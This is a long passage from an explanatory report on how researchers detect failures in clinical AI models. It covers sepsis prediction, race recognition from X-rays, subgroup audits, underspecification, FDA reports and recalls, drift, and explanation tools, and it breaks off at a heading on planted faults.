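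Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it, and is much harder to interpret than the first version. Epic also changed the training target to a standard clinical definition of sepsis and let each hospital adjust the model to its own records.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of Epic's sepsis model over 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version, which is less readable, did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic changed the target, the type of model and the local training together, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed.

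The 2026 study also found weaknesses in the new version. When the researchers set the alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share of cases ranged from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that used another's threshold could get far too many alarms or far too few.

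Epic also advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore had to exclude patients who developed sepsis in that window, who made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model had no reliable prediction for these patients, and the AUCs do not include them. These findings all came from comparing the model's scores with patients' records.

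In August 2025, Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan study detected its failures.

### A signal that nobody could locate

Earlier audits had shown that X-ray models were more likely to wrongly label Black patients and women as healthy. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) investigated one possible reason, that networks could tell a patient's race from the image. Radiologists generally believed this was almost impossible.

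The researchers trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms in several collections. On chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images, the AUCs for Asian, Black and White patients ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. For mammograms, the AUC was 0.81. The chest X-ray networks kept most of their accuracy when tested on other collections, so their predictions probably did not depend on a local quirk such as a hospital's label.

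Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out what the networks were using. They took the obvious candidates one at a time and measured how well each predicted race without the image:

- Body mass index had an AUC of 0.55.
- The patient's diagnoses reached at most 0.61.
- Breast density and age together also reached 0.61.
- A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65.

Removing the brightest parts of the X-ray, which include bone, made little difference. Networks could often do almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. They even succeeded with images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Differences in disease may have contributed something, though, because a network trained on data with an equal distribution of disease reached an AUC of only 0.75.

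Saliency maps did not help explain how the networks predicted race. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions that the maps had highlighted, the networks' predictions were less accurate but still better than chance. They described this part of the work as "non-contributory". The researchers had full access to the models and a specific question, but could not answer it with any of the several kinds of explanation they tried.

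An ability to recognise race is not itself a failure, and the study did not find any new difference in how accurately models diagnose disease. Its discussion section states that models appear to use this ability to produce different outcomes for different racial groups, but the experiments do not establish that. The networks were trained to predict race, and a network trained to find pneumonia might not use the same information.

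They doubt that designers can remove racial information from images, and recommend measuring performance separately by race, sex and age. Such a subgroup audit can reveal a gap in accuracy even if designers cannot explain which features the model is using.

Later work suggests that how well models can infer patients' demographics varies with the type of data. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks were less accurate on race and did not generalize well to other institutions. The researchers attribute what success the networks had to known differences between the groups of patients. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so designers may not be able to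 prevent this by leaving images out.

### Averages in newer models

The same kinds of failure appear in the newest systems, including vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined general-purpose models and medically adapted ones such as MedGemma, and found that average accuracy hid a collapse in performance on particular diagnoses. The researchers compare this with the chest drain problem, except that here the models perform poorly on a whole diagnosis rather than a subtype of one.

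The researchers tried to rule out faults in their test. A program had extracted the labels in a popular X-ray collection from radiologists' reports, and some were wrong, so they repeated their main result on images in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax. When comparing demographic groups, they gave every group the same mix of findings so that a model would not look biased just because one group had harder cases.

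A broad model is more work to check this way. A sepsis model has one output to compare with the records, but a vision-language model can answer questions about any disease, so someone has to decide which diagnoses to test separately.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) addresses failures that do not match any recorded category. Small differences in how a machine captures an image can reduce accuracy without appearing in the patient's record, so an audit by age, sex or diagnosis will not find the resulting failures. Programs that group images by the network's internal description may also miss them, because training pushes a network to ignore such differences. The researchers look for failures in the images' spatial frequencies, the balance of fine texture and broad shapes.

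### How the failures came to light

The table groups eight cases by how researchers first detected the problem. "Testing" means comparing a model's outputs with known answers, including on images the researchers had altered.

| Failure | Who found it | What raised suspicion | Role of explanation tools | Were patients exposed? | Detected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia model recognised the hospital (Zech and colleagues) | Researchers who rebuilt a published model | Photograph models did worse on new data | Located a marker afterwards | No | Testing |
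| Skin cancer model reacted to ink (Winkler and colleagues) | Researchers testing an approved device | General concern about its limits | Supported the result | Possibly | Testing |
| Pneumothorax model relied on drains (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues) | Radiologists and computer scientists | A pattern among missed cases | None in the discovery | No | A clinician's review of errors |
| COVID-19 models relied on markers and position (DeGrave and colleagues) | Researchers who rebuilt published models | The way teams had pooled their data | Identified the shortcuts | Unclear, probably few | Testing and explanation tools |
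| First Epic model missed most sepsis (Michigan study) | Researchers at a university hospital | Wide use with little independent checking | None | Yes | Testing |
| Networks could recognise race (Gichoya and colleagues) | Academic researchers | Earlier gaps in accuracy between racial groups | Tried without success | No | Testing |
| Second Epic model raised many false alarms and had a first-hour gap (Wong and colleagues) | Researchers in four health systems | The first version's record | None | Yes | Testing |
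| Vision-language models failed on particular findings (*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure*) | Researchers using X-ray collections | Earlier work on hidden weak groups | None in the comparison | Unknown | Testing |

Testing alone detected six of the eight failures, testing combined with explanation tools detected one, and a clinician's review of errors detected one. Explanation tools alone detected none. If heat maps are given equal credit with testing in the pneumonia and ink cases, the count becomes four for testing alone, three for testing combined with explanation tools, and one for the clinician's review. Nobody found any of the eight by reading the model itself, which is how the pneumonia researchers had found the asthma rule.

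Researchers found the faults in the X-ray cases using stored images, so these cases do not support the view of Challen and colleagues that such faults become apparent only after prolonged use. The first Epic model fits that view better, although it was a simple formula.

The eight cases are not fully independent. Four used the NIH's chest X-rays, and three of those four used the same network design. Academics can examine public images and published models more easily than most commercial systems. The table includes far fewer models than the FDA's list.

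The record is also weak evidence of how often designers catch their own mistakes. A company that finds a shortcut before release can fix it and has no obvious reason to publish the finding. Outsiders do publish, so they would dominate a table like this even if designers found most faults first.

A more basic limit is that nobody can count undiscovered failures. Suppose that clinical models contain 100 serious faults, that testing could reveal 50 of them, and that only explanation tools could reveal another 30. If researchers tested nearly every model but examined few with explanation tools, testing would have found almost all the known faults. The remaining 20 would be missing from the record because neither method could reveal them.

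## How far can testing and monitoring find failures nobody suspects?

In most of the recorded cases, researchers had a reason to look for the fault they found. Before anyone had measured the effect, Zech and colleagues predicted that networks might learn to spot chest drains, and DeGrave and colleagues distrusted how other teams had pooled X-rays. Once someone suspects a particular fault, it is usually easy to design a test for it. London's view that testing can replace explanation is harder to defend for faults that nobody has thought of. Designers can look for faults from outside a model in several ways, but each requires the tester to suspect something, though sometimes very little.

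### Testing in another hospital

External validation requires the least suspicion, because designers only have to suspect that hospitals differ in some way that matters. They run the model on another hospital's cases without changing the model or its alarm threshold.

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, tested their hip fracture network on X-rays from a second hospital. They had trained it on 45,786 X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, where its AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. On 81 X-rays from Stanford University's hospital in California, its AUC was 0.980, so it still ranked patients almost perfectly. But the balance between sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold had shifted substantially. The researchers considered this a barrier to safe use, and they would have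 missed it if they had looked only at the AUC.

Such shifts can be large. In *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019), Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues cite a system for detecting abnormal chest X-rays whose specificity at one fixed threshold ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets. On the worst dataset, it flagged about 43 of every 100 normal X-rays as abnormal. The 2026 comparison of Epic's sepsis models similarly found that hospitals needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases.

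Testing at a second hospital exposes a fault only if that hospital differs from the first in the feature that the model wrongly relies on. A model that relies on chest drains, for instance, may pass if drains appear in the same kinds of X-rays at both hospitals. Testing can also miss faults that affect only the cases it leaves out. The researchers first selected 146 Stanford X-rays, then excluded 65 because the patients had metal implants. They had also excluded implants from the training data, so the results do not show how the network would perform on a patient with a metal hip.

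Designers have often skipped external validation. Kelly and colleagues cite a review in which only 6% of 516 studies of AI for medical imaging had included it. By 2022, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues put the share at around a third.

### Subgroup audits and the number of patients they need

A subgroup audit depends more on prior suspicion, because designers must think a group matters before they measure the model's errors in it. They also need a record of who belongs to the group.

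Companies publish few results for separate patient groups. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, a 2025 review of authorised devices, found that only half had a reported clinical performance study. Fewer than a third of those studies included data by sex, and a quarter addressed age groups.

Even designers who publish everything may test too few patients to see a problem. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases of a disease in most patients but only 70% in a group that makes up 1% of patients. Designers test it on 5,000 people, of whom 500 are ill, including five from the group. On average, the model detects 3.5 of those five cases and 445.5 of the other 495. Its overall sensitivity is therefore 449/500, or 89.8%, and nobody would investigate a drop of 0.2 percentage points.

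Looking at the group separately barely helps, because it contains only five ill patients. The model has about a 53% chance of catching four or five of them, which would suggest a sensitivity of 80% or 100%. To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d with 95% confidence, designers need roughly this many ill patients:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.7 and d = 0.1, n is about 81. Only one test patient in 1,000 is both ill and in the group, so designers who test patients as they arrive would need to test about 81,000. The AI group of the Swedish breast screening trial had fewer women than that.

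Designers who already suspect the group need far fewer patients. They can search hospital records for 81 ill patients who belong to it and test the model on those patients alone, which reduces the work about a thousandfold. This is a strong reason to value anything that helps designers decide where to look, such as a clinician's hunch, a readable model of the same data or an explanation tool.

Designers can't check every group of patients. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes the number of factors that might matter as "near to infinite". Even 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient, combined three at a time, define 9,120 groups.

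Checking many small groups also produces false leads. If a model's true detection rate is 90%, it has about an 8% chance of catching three or fewer cases in a group with five ill patients. Among 100 such groups, about eight would look bad by chance. For this reason, Liu and colleagues treat subgroup results as leads that designers should confirm in a larger sample.

### Letting a program look for weak groups

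Designers can also use a program to find groups that nobody has listed, as the chest drain researchers did. The program groups similar test cases and ranks the groups by error rate. A clinician then tries to work out what the cases in the worst groups have in common.

The tester doesn't have to suspect any group in advance, but somebody has to choose how the program describes each case. If the description leaves out the feature that causes the errors, the affected patients will be scattered among other groups. This may be why the program in the chest drain study succeeded with drains but not with bone X-rays. That program also used the network's internal description of each image, so the method sometimes requires access to the network's internals.

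The program picks out the worst of many groups, so some will look weak only by chance. Designers need a fresh set of cases to find out which weaknesses are real, and confirming a weakness in a group that makes up 1% of patients still takes as many ill patients as before.

Designers can also apply this kind of analysis to the data before they train a model. Liu and colleagues give an example with brain scans from several hospitals. A standard method for finding the main ways images differ showed that the largest differences were between hospitals. If one hospital had supplied more of the patients with a disease, a network could have learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. These differences would give designers reason to suspect that shortcut, and they could adjust the images to make the hospitals' scans more alike.

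### Changing inputs and flagging unfamiliar ones

A tester can also change one thing about a case and see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a contrastive evaluation. The experiments with surgical ink and X-ray markers worked this way. Because the patient stays the same, a few cases can reveal a large effect, and the test may not need a confirmed diagnosis. If turning a photograph of a mole upside down changes the output from harmless to malignant, at least one of the two outputs is wrong.

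The tester must suspect that a particular feature affects the system's output, or at least think of a general kind of change that shouldn't affect it, such as rotating an image. Kelly and colleagues cite a study in which a system misdiagnosed harmless moles as malignant after researchers rotated the images. Testing rotation requires little knowledge of skin cancer, but only someone who knows that surgeons mark suspicious moles would think of testing ink. Unlike the pneumonia records, an image also has no list of features to change one by one.

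Another method is to flag patients who differ from those in the training data and refer them to a doctor. The program stores a summary of the training data, measures how far each new case is from it, and withholds the prediction if the distance exceeds a limit. For example, if the training patients had an average age of 70 with a standard deviation of 10 years, a patient aged 25 would be 4.5 standard deviations below the average. A real program would also have to check combinations of values, since a patient's age, weight and blood pressure can each be ordinary but rarely occur together.

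Designers have to decide which differences count as unfamiliar, though they don't have to predict how the model will fail on such patients. Liu and colleagues warn that the complexity of medical data makes this decision difficult. A difference too small for a person to notice can also cause a serious error. Kelly and colleagues wrote that the field needed to detect unfamiliar inputs, and did not report that anyone had solved the problem.

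The method also does not help with faults that affect familiar kinds of patient. In the chest drain study, collapsed lungs without a drain were common enough to count as familiar.

### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues combine several of these methods in a procedure that developers or hospitals can follow. Auditors first define what the system is for, who will use it and how it should affect patients. They then map the path from the original data to the clinical decision and list how each step could fail. They collect the test data, earlier evaluations and documentation before testing the model. Finally, they decide what to do about the risks and plan another audit.

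Auditors decide which risks to investigate first by scoring each one for severity, likely frequency, and how easily staff would detect it before it caused harm. In the hip fracture audit, severity ran from 1 (a minor problem) to 4 (a failure that could injure or kill a patient), and frequency ran from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The auditors left out the detection score because staff could not easily have detected most of the risks in their existing routine. The combined score only ranks the risks against each other, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating any value as safe.

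The list of risks depends on what the auditors can imagine, and their experience of human mistakes may mislead them. Liu and colleagues report that 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, such as not searching the whole image or stopping after finding one abnormality. Fatigue does not affect how a network searches an image, so its mistakes are likely to differ from human ones, even if it makes the same number.

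Testing therefore includes a step that doesn't depend on the list. A clinician reads every case the model got wrong, both missed disease and false alarms, and looks for patterns or surprises. In the hip fracture audit, the network made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those of people with Paget's disease, which thickens and deforms bone. Liu and colleagues also show a network missing an extremely obvious fracture, which a list of fractures that doctors find difficult would not have included.

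Reviewing a network's errors one by one is probably the best of these methods for finding a fault nobody suspects, but it requires enough errors to form a pattern. If a network missed 5% of the 200 fractures in the audit's test set, the clinician would have only ten missed fractures to review. The clinician must also be able to see what they have in common, which may be impossible if the cause is a faint difference in image texture.

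Liu and colleagues think that auditors can get most of the benefit of direct access to a model's code by submitting new cases and examining the outputs. This supports London's side of the argument. But Liu and colleagues count a correct answer as an error if the system reached it through a flawed process, because that flaw suggests the system will fail later. Auditors who review only wrong answers will miss these cases. To find them, they must change the inputs or use an explanation tool, and Liu and colleagues recommend both.

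### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Developers usually test a model on a randomly chosen part of the original data that they set aside before training. D'Amour and colleagues found that the same design and training data can produce many models that score equally well on this test but behave differently in a new setting, a problem they call underspecification.

Suppose that every diseased eye in a set of photographs has both small bleeds and yellow deposits, and that no healthy eye has either. One network learns to detect bleeds and another learns to detect deposits. Both classify every test photograph correctly. In a new clinic, some patients with the disease have bleeds but no deposits, so the first network detects their disease and the second misses it. The designers could not have used the original test to choose between the networks, because it contained no eye with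 only one of the signs.

Designers train a model to have a low average error on data like its training data, but many models may come equally close to the lowest possible error. Arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights, then determine which of these models the designers get. They may therefore, without knowing it, in effect be choosing the model's behaviour in a particular hospital at random.

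D'Amour and colleagues tested this by training ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, using designs that their team had intended for real use. The networks differed only in the random starting weights for the last stage of training. Their AUCs were similar on 3,712 ordinary test images, but varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from their training data, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Two of the networks gave almost equally trustworthy probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but one network's probabilities were clearly more trustworthy than the other's for the new camera.

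D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten networks for classifying skin conditions. Accuracy varied more between networks for some skin types than it did overall, so one network might pass an audit for equal performance while another failed. This evidence is weaker because chance could easily account for the variation in three of the four skin types examined, and they describe the result for the remaining one, type IV on a six-point scale of skin colour, as exploratory (p = 0.03).

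Underspecification differs from a shortcut that improves a network's score. If a hospital's label predicts disease better than anything in the lungs, a network must use the label to get the best score, and every copy is likely to learn it. But when bleeds and deposits predict disease equally well, a better network exists with the same score, and the designers have no way to recognise it. They could therefore improve the model's behaviour without losing accuracy if they knew which behaviour to ask for.

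The finding also suggests a test that designers can run with little idea of what might be wrong. They can train several copies of a model and look for cases on which the copies disagree. D'Amour and colleagues did this with networks that classify everyday photographs. Pairs of copies disagreed on about 25% of images from the usual test collection, and on 51% of images from a collection of the same kinds of object that other researchers had gathered differently. In a hospital, a rise in disagreement could warn designers that the training data had not settled how the model should handle new cases, even before anyone had confirmed the diagnoses. But if every copy had learned the same shortcut, the copies would agree on the wrong answer and designers would get no warning.

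Interpretable models can be underspecified too, but a designer could see which sign the model used and ask an eye specialist whether it was the right one. With an opaque model, the designer has to find or create a photograph with only one of the signs, which requires knowing which signs to separate.

### Reports from hospitals and patients

After release, a model is used on far more patients than any test could include. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices to the FDA. For *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) collected the reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and found 943, linked to a set of 823 devices.

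Most of these reports reveal little about AI. A home blood glucose monitor and a machine that identifies bacteria accounted for 594 of them, or 63%. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, but in their own breakdown by product type, the four largest types account for only 82%. Either way, most AI devices had few reports or none. The makers of the two most-reported products may have reported problems more diligently than others. Nobody can calculate a failure rate, because the database does not record how often people used each device.

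Many of the reports also lack the details that an investigator would need to find a common cause.

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The missing locations are a particular problem because a fault that appears at only one hospital is a typical sign of distribution shift. The categories can also mislead. Two reports list a patient's death, but neither person reporting it blamed the device. In another, the person reporting blamed a heart test for missing a patient's disease, but the manufacturer later attributed the mistake to a human analyst.

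The main problem is that each report concerns one event, and better forms would not change that. Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy. The model may still be right, since it also gave a 20% chance of that result. But if it gives 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 have the disease, it is overestimating the risk. A doctor who sees only one of those patients has no malfunction to report. For the same reason, the reporting system does not capture higher error rates in one ethnic group or a gradual loss of accuracy. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on changes in performance and conditions of use.

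Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), which reprints a Reuters investigation, counts at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 for devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them mention problems with software, algorithms or programming.

Its main example is TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injury in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured, most of them when the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. The company that now owns TruDi says no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury. The reports are a reason to investigate the system, but they aren't enough to tell whether the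 AI caused injuries, because they don't establish causes or show how many more operations used the system in the later period.

### What recalls add

A recall is a stronger sign of trouble, because a company or regulator has decided that a product needs correction or removal. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. Better testing might have caught these early problems.

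Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalled devices among 903, with a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Adjusting for other differences between devices narrows this gap, which weakens the evidence for testing. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, Ren and colleagues estimate a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around both figures is much larger than the difference between them.

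The number of recalls is also a poor measure of hidden faults in models. Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. The most commonly reported problem with recalled devices was that people had not used them as the manufacturer expected. The study did not compare opaque models with interpretable ones, so it cannot show whether opacity makes a recall more likely.

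*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study, found recalls for 5.8% of AI devices and reported adverse events for 5.2%, both lower than the rates for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may fail less often, or people may be less likely to notice and report their failures, because a missed tumour, unlike a broken pump, may look like an ordinary mistake by the doctor.

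### Drift and updates

A model that was safe at release can become less accurate through drift, a distribution shift over time, even if its code stays the same. Hatherley's *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* gives several examples. A hospital might replace its records software, so that the same information reaches the model in a different format. Wealthier people might move into a poor district and bring a different pattern of disease. A celebrity might announce a rare diagnosis, leading many more people with mild symptoms to ask for a test.

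Designers can look for drift by comparing new inputs with old ones, or by comparing the model's outputs with confirmed diagnoses. They can compare inputs immediately, but many changes in inputs are harmless. They need confirmed diagnoses to learn whether accuracy has fallen, and Liu and colleagues point out that hospitals do not routinely collect these for every case. Patients whom the model wrongly clears are the least likely to have one, because nobody orders further tests, so a monitoring program may miss the errors that matter most.

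Regulators want companies to do more of this work. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance says manufacturers should have a plan for monitoring performance after release, according to *From Bench to Bedside*, an article on the regulation of health AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) invited comments on how to monitor devices that use generative AI.

The usual remedy for drift is to update the model with newer data. Hatherley distinguishes occasional updates when somebody notices a problem, updates that follow constant monitoring, and continuous updates as new data arrive. But Hatherley also cites research in which adding data sometimes lowered overall accuracy or worsened performance for the group the model already served worst.

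Updates also create update opacity. In Hatherley's example, a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and receives one diagnosis, then enters the same symptoms for another patient after an update and receives a different one. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better, and the doctor has no way to judge between the two. Two hospitals that have each updated their own copy with local data can also receive different diagnoses for the same symptoms on the same day.

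Doctors learn through experience when to rely on a system. Hatherley cites experiments in which an update disrupted this knowledge, and users and the system together performed worse until the users adjusted. Testing the updated model alone would not reveal the problem, because the model itself may have improved.

Designers are in a better position than doctors because they can compare the old and new versions on stored cases. If they have already collected cases from 81 ill patients in a group they worry about, they can reuse those cases after every update. This protects the groups that designers know about, but an update can create a weakness in a group whose cases nobody has collected. Designers would then face the original problem of finding it among tens of thousands of patients. Stored cases also become less useful with age, because they predate the drift that made the update necessary.

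### Accurate predictions that lead to harm

All the testing described so far aims to find wrong predictions. But accurate predictions can also lead to harm, as the asthma case showed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how such harm can stay hidden even after doctors start using a model to decide whom to treat.

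They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients likely to live long enough to benefit. It builds a model that predicts whether a patient will survive six months, based on how fast the tumour is growing. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and doctors stop treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are those it would have helped.

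The figures below are invented, for 100 patients with each type of tumour.

| Tumour | Predicted survival | Survival before the model, when everyone had radiotherapy | Survival afterwards | Radiotherapy afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70% | Yes |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 50% | 30% | No |

The AUC rises even though 20 more patients die within six months once the hospital uses the model. Before the hospital uses it, 120 patients survive and 80 die, which gives 9,600 pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. The survivor has the higher predicted survival in 3,500 pairs, and the two are tied in 4,600. With each tie counted as half, the AUC is 5,800/9,600, or about 0.60. Afterwards, 100 patients survive and 100 die. The survivor has the higher prediction in 4,900 of the 10,000 pairs, with 4,200 ties, so the AUC is 0.70. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would conclude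 that the model was working better.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen when a hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. In their simulations, harmful models kept or improved their AUC even without extreme treatment effects. Real hospitals have more complicated policies, so the proof shows that the danger exists, but not how common it is.

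Conversely, a model can look less accurate because it has helped patients. If it identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors give them an effective drug, fewer of them will have a heart attack, so more of the model's predictions will look wrong. A hospital that withdrew the model because its AUC fell would harm its patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect could help explain poor results such as those of Epic's first sepsis model, though that model's badly chosen training target is another possible explanation.

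Calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies, gives a better warning than the AUC. In the example, the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay perfectly calibrated after adoption only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment makes no difference. A loss of calibration can therefore be a sign of benefit or harm. Here, survival is lower than predicted, which suggests harm, but a designer might mistake this for ordinary drift and retrain the model on the new records. The updated model would correctly predict 30% survival, so the warning would disappear and doctors would have even more reason to withhold radiotherapy.

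Making the model readable would not solve this problem. A designer who read it would correctly learn that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but not how much radiotherapy helps them, because the model does not contain that information. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend building models that estimate what would happen to a patient under each treatment, instead of what usually happens to similar patients.

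To detect the harm, the hospital would need to record who received radiotherapy and who survived, and compare the results for each tumour type before and after adopting the model. The comparison would show that treatment had stopped for fast-growing tumours and that survival had dropped from 50% to 30%. It could still mislead if something else changed at the same time, such as the hospital starting to use a new drug. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer a trial like the one planned for the pneumonia models, in which only randomly chosen doctors have access to the model.

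A trial that measures patient outcomes can reveal harm nobody suspected, because it records what happens to patients whatever the cause, though harm to a small group may not show up in the average. Few companies have collected this kind of evidence. A 2026 article is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

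## Do explanation tools show designers failures they did not suspect?

Designers who test a model from outside need some idea of what to test, and explanation tools might supply it. In the eight failures described earlier, the tools located several faults or added evidence for them, but detected none alone. The tools may be poor at revealing faults that nobody suspects, or few people may have used them for that. Researchers can help settle the question by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether people who don't know about it find it.

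### How the main tools work

The simplest saliency map uses the derivative of the network's output with respect to the input image, as *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* describes. For each pixel xᵢ, the program calculates the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the output f would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the pixels with the steepest slopes. These maps tend to be speckled. A later version, SmoothGrad, averages the maps from several copies of the image with random noise added. Another, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the network and marks broad regions.

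These maps show where the influential pixels are, but not what the network detected there. A chest drain can run through the same part of the X-ray as the collapsed lung it treats, so a map that marks this area does not show whether the network detected the drain or the collapsed lung.

SHAP, a feature attribution method, explains predictions from tables of patient data using Shapley values, which average each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a model predicts the risk of death from only temperature and oxygen level. With neither value available, the program fills in typical ones, and the predicted risk is 10%. The predicted risk is 14% with only the patient's temperature, 16% with only the oxygen level, and 30% with both.

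- Temperature adds 4 percentage points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, an average of 9.
- Oxygen level adds 6 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, an average of 11.

The two scores, 9 and 11, add up to the full rise of 20 points. On their own, the two features would add only 4 + 6 = 10 points, so half of the rise comes from the combination. A designer who read the scores would not learn that the model treats feverish patients with low oxygen as a special case.

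LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) changes one patient's data many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple formula to them. The formula approximates the model for patients similar to that one and may be wrong for others.

A counterfactual image is a picture redrawn to change the clinical model's diagnosis while staying as similar as possible to the original. Designers train a second network, called a generator, to produce it. If the model calls a mole malignant after the generator darkens it and removes some hairs, the model may be relying on darkness, hair or both. Running the clinical model on the new picture confirms that the diagnosis changed, but a person still has to work out what changed in the picture.

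Each of these explanations covers one patient, and nobody can look through 100,000 of them. A program can group similar explanations and show a person a few from each group, along with any that resemble no others. If 300 saliency maps out of 10,000 highlight the same corner of the image, a designer may discover a hospital's label there that they had not thought to look for. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that look for outliers among explanations and among the concepts inside a network. People with medical knowledge must then judge whether what the program flags is a fault.

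### Reading concepts from a network's internal activity

Before it reaches a diagnosis, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, one for each unit (neuron) in a layer. Designers can try to find out what a neuron responds to by collecting the images that activate it most. If those images all contain a ruler, the neuron probably detects rulers. Pahde and colleagues point out that this is difficult because several neurons may respond to the same thing, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

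One solution is to look for a direction, a weighted combination of neurons. Designers collect images with and without a ruler and find the weights h that best distinguish the two sets. They can then score any image x by multiplying its activations a(x) by those weights and summing, hᵀa(x). The scores rank a whole collection by how likely each image is to contain a ruler, which saves a lot of labelling. But designers have to think of rulers before they can collect the two sets of images.

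A sparse autoencoder does not need a named concept. It is a small extra network that rewrites the list of numbers as a longer list in which most entries are zero. According to *Glyph* (2026), which applies the method to clinical data, this encourages each entry to correspond to a single clinical concept. *SCALE* (2026) uses one on microscope images of cancer, where a network describes each small tile of tissue with 1,536 numbers and the autoencoder turns them into 12,288:

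z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)  x̂ = W₂z + b₂

loss = average of (‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁)

Here x is the original description of a tile, z is the longer one, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from z. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises a large total across the entries of z, so training favours describing each tile with few active entries. λ sets the balance between the two parts. Each entry, or feature, is a candidate concept, which a person or a language model names by looking at the images in which it is strongest.

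In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), ten features were enough to recover 87.8% of a medical image model's performance on downstream tasks. A doctor could review ten features in an afternoon, but a rare fault might still lie in the information those features leave out.

### Planted faults that people did not know about

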